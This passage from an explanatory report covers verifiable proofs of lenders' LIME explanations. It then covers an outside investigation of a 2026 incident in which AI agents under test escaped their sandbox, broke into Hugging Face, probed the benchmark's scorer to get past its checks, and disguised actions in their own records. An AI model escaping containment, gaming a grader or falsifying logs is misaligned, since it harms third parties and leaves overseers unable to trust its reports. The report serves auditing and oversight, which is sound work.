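1. Before it takes applications, the lender publishes a *commitment* to its model. Like a hash, this ties the lender to one set of parameters, and it reveals nothing about them.
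2. The applicant sends their data and a random number. The lender combines this with a random number of its own, to which it has also committed, and uses the result to generate LIME's artificial neighbours.
3. The lender returns the decision, the explanation and a proof that it computed both with the committed model.
4. The applicant's software checks the proof.

The shared random number stops the lender from rerunning LIME until it gets a convenient answer, and the commitment stops the lender from using one model for decisions and another for explanations. Kareem and Çeliktaş, whose signed decision records depend on an honest issuer, list this general kind of verifiable computation as future work.

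The proofs are quick to verify but fairly slow to generate. On a server with 64 processors, one took up to 1.5 minutes to generate and 0.12 seconds to verify, and occupied 13 kilobytes. The variant that Yadav and colleagues favour averaged 1.17 minutes per proof, so a lender with 100,000 refusals a year would need to run one such server for 81 days. A version that starts from the nearest applicant with a different decision took almost five minutes per proof. The models were also tiny, either neural networks with two layers of 16 units or groups of five or six decision trees. Rounding the neural networks' parameters for the proof lowered their accuracy by about one percentage point.

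The proof shows that the lender ran a stated method on a committed model, but not that the method describes the model faithfully. LIME's misleading formula for the credit refusal would also come with a valid proof. Yadav and colleagues warn that a lender could also train the model itself to produce harmless-looking explanations. Preventing this would require a proof of how the lender trained the model, and other researchers are working on such proofs.

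Proofs of the predictions in the letter would be more useful to an applicant. Earlier systems that Yadav and colleagues cite can already prove that a confidential model gives a certain output for a certain input. The lender could use one to prove that its committed model still refuses the application with low debt alone or a long history alone, and grants it with both. The applicant would then know what would have changed the decision, without having to trust LIME or see the model.

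### Establishing the agents' reasons in the Hugging Face incident

Outsiders with enough records can sometimes work out why an AI system acted as it did, even if nobody kept the records for that purpose. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI invited researchers from two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. The researchers published their findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

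They had far more access than anyone who disputes a loan:

- six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits
- more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged
- about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions, including their unedited chains of thought
- free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, for analysis and experiments

OpenAI also limited the investigators' access. It set the period they could study, from 26 June to 13 July, and excluded earlier incidents in training, its own investigation and its planned remedies. It could remove any non-public information from the published report except the scope and terms of the work, and it allowed only thirty direct quotations from the chains of thought. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they say so, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They also admit that they didn't want to discourage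 companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

The main disagreement was about motive. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers that would let them pass the benchmark. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might host solutions relevant to their tasks. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that graded the agents, rather than by stealing answers.

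They have a good argument for this. The agents had already found a way to produce the expected answers, so they had little to gain from stealing them. But they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, and they wanted to know how to get past that check. This explanation rests on more than what the agents wrote about their own motives, which would be weaker evidence because self-explanations often leave things out. The messages are also better evidence than reasons given afterwards, because other agents relied on them to coordinate.

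The two accounts are partly compatible, since an agent could study the scorer because it wants to pass the benchmark. Wijk and colleagues also use the word "seemed" and call their answers preliminary. The transcripts were so long that the researchers left much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, and their data did not include all of the relevant activity. A direct test would be to tell agents in a properly sealed environment that the scorer looks only at the answers, and see whether they still try to study it.

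The agents had also looked for ways to falsify their own records, and had successfully disguised actions in about 7% of the transcripts evaluated. All the cases the researchers saw were small. An auditor who relies on logs that the audited system can alter has the same problem, which is another reason to keep a second log elsewhere.

At first, the researchers could not be sure that they had seen enough transcripts. After they pointed out gaps in the data in a draft, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a broader set. An auditor who accepted the first batch might have unknowingly drawn conclusions from an unrepresentative sample.

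The two reports also don't independently confirm each other. OpenAI says the outside assessment informed its own analysis, and Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. Where both reports make the same point, they may be relying on the same evidence.

The investigation largely did not cover why OpenAI had ended up with agents that behaved like this. OpenAI reports that some of them were trained when agents could already message each other and reach the internet in ways it had not intended. That may be part of the cause, but the outside researchers had no mandate to test it. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR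 accepts that this could take weeks or months.

A commenter on the version posted on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, criticised OpenAI for its restrictive terms. They wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and suggested that the law should require this for serious incidents if companies don't offer it.
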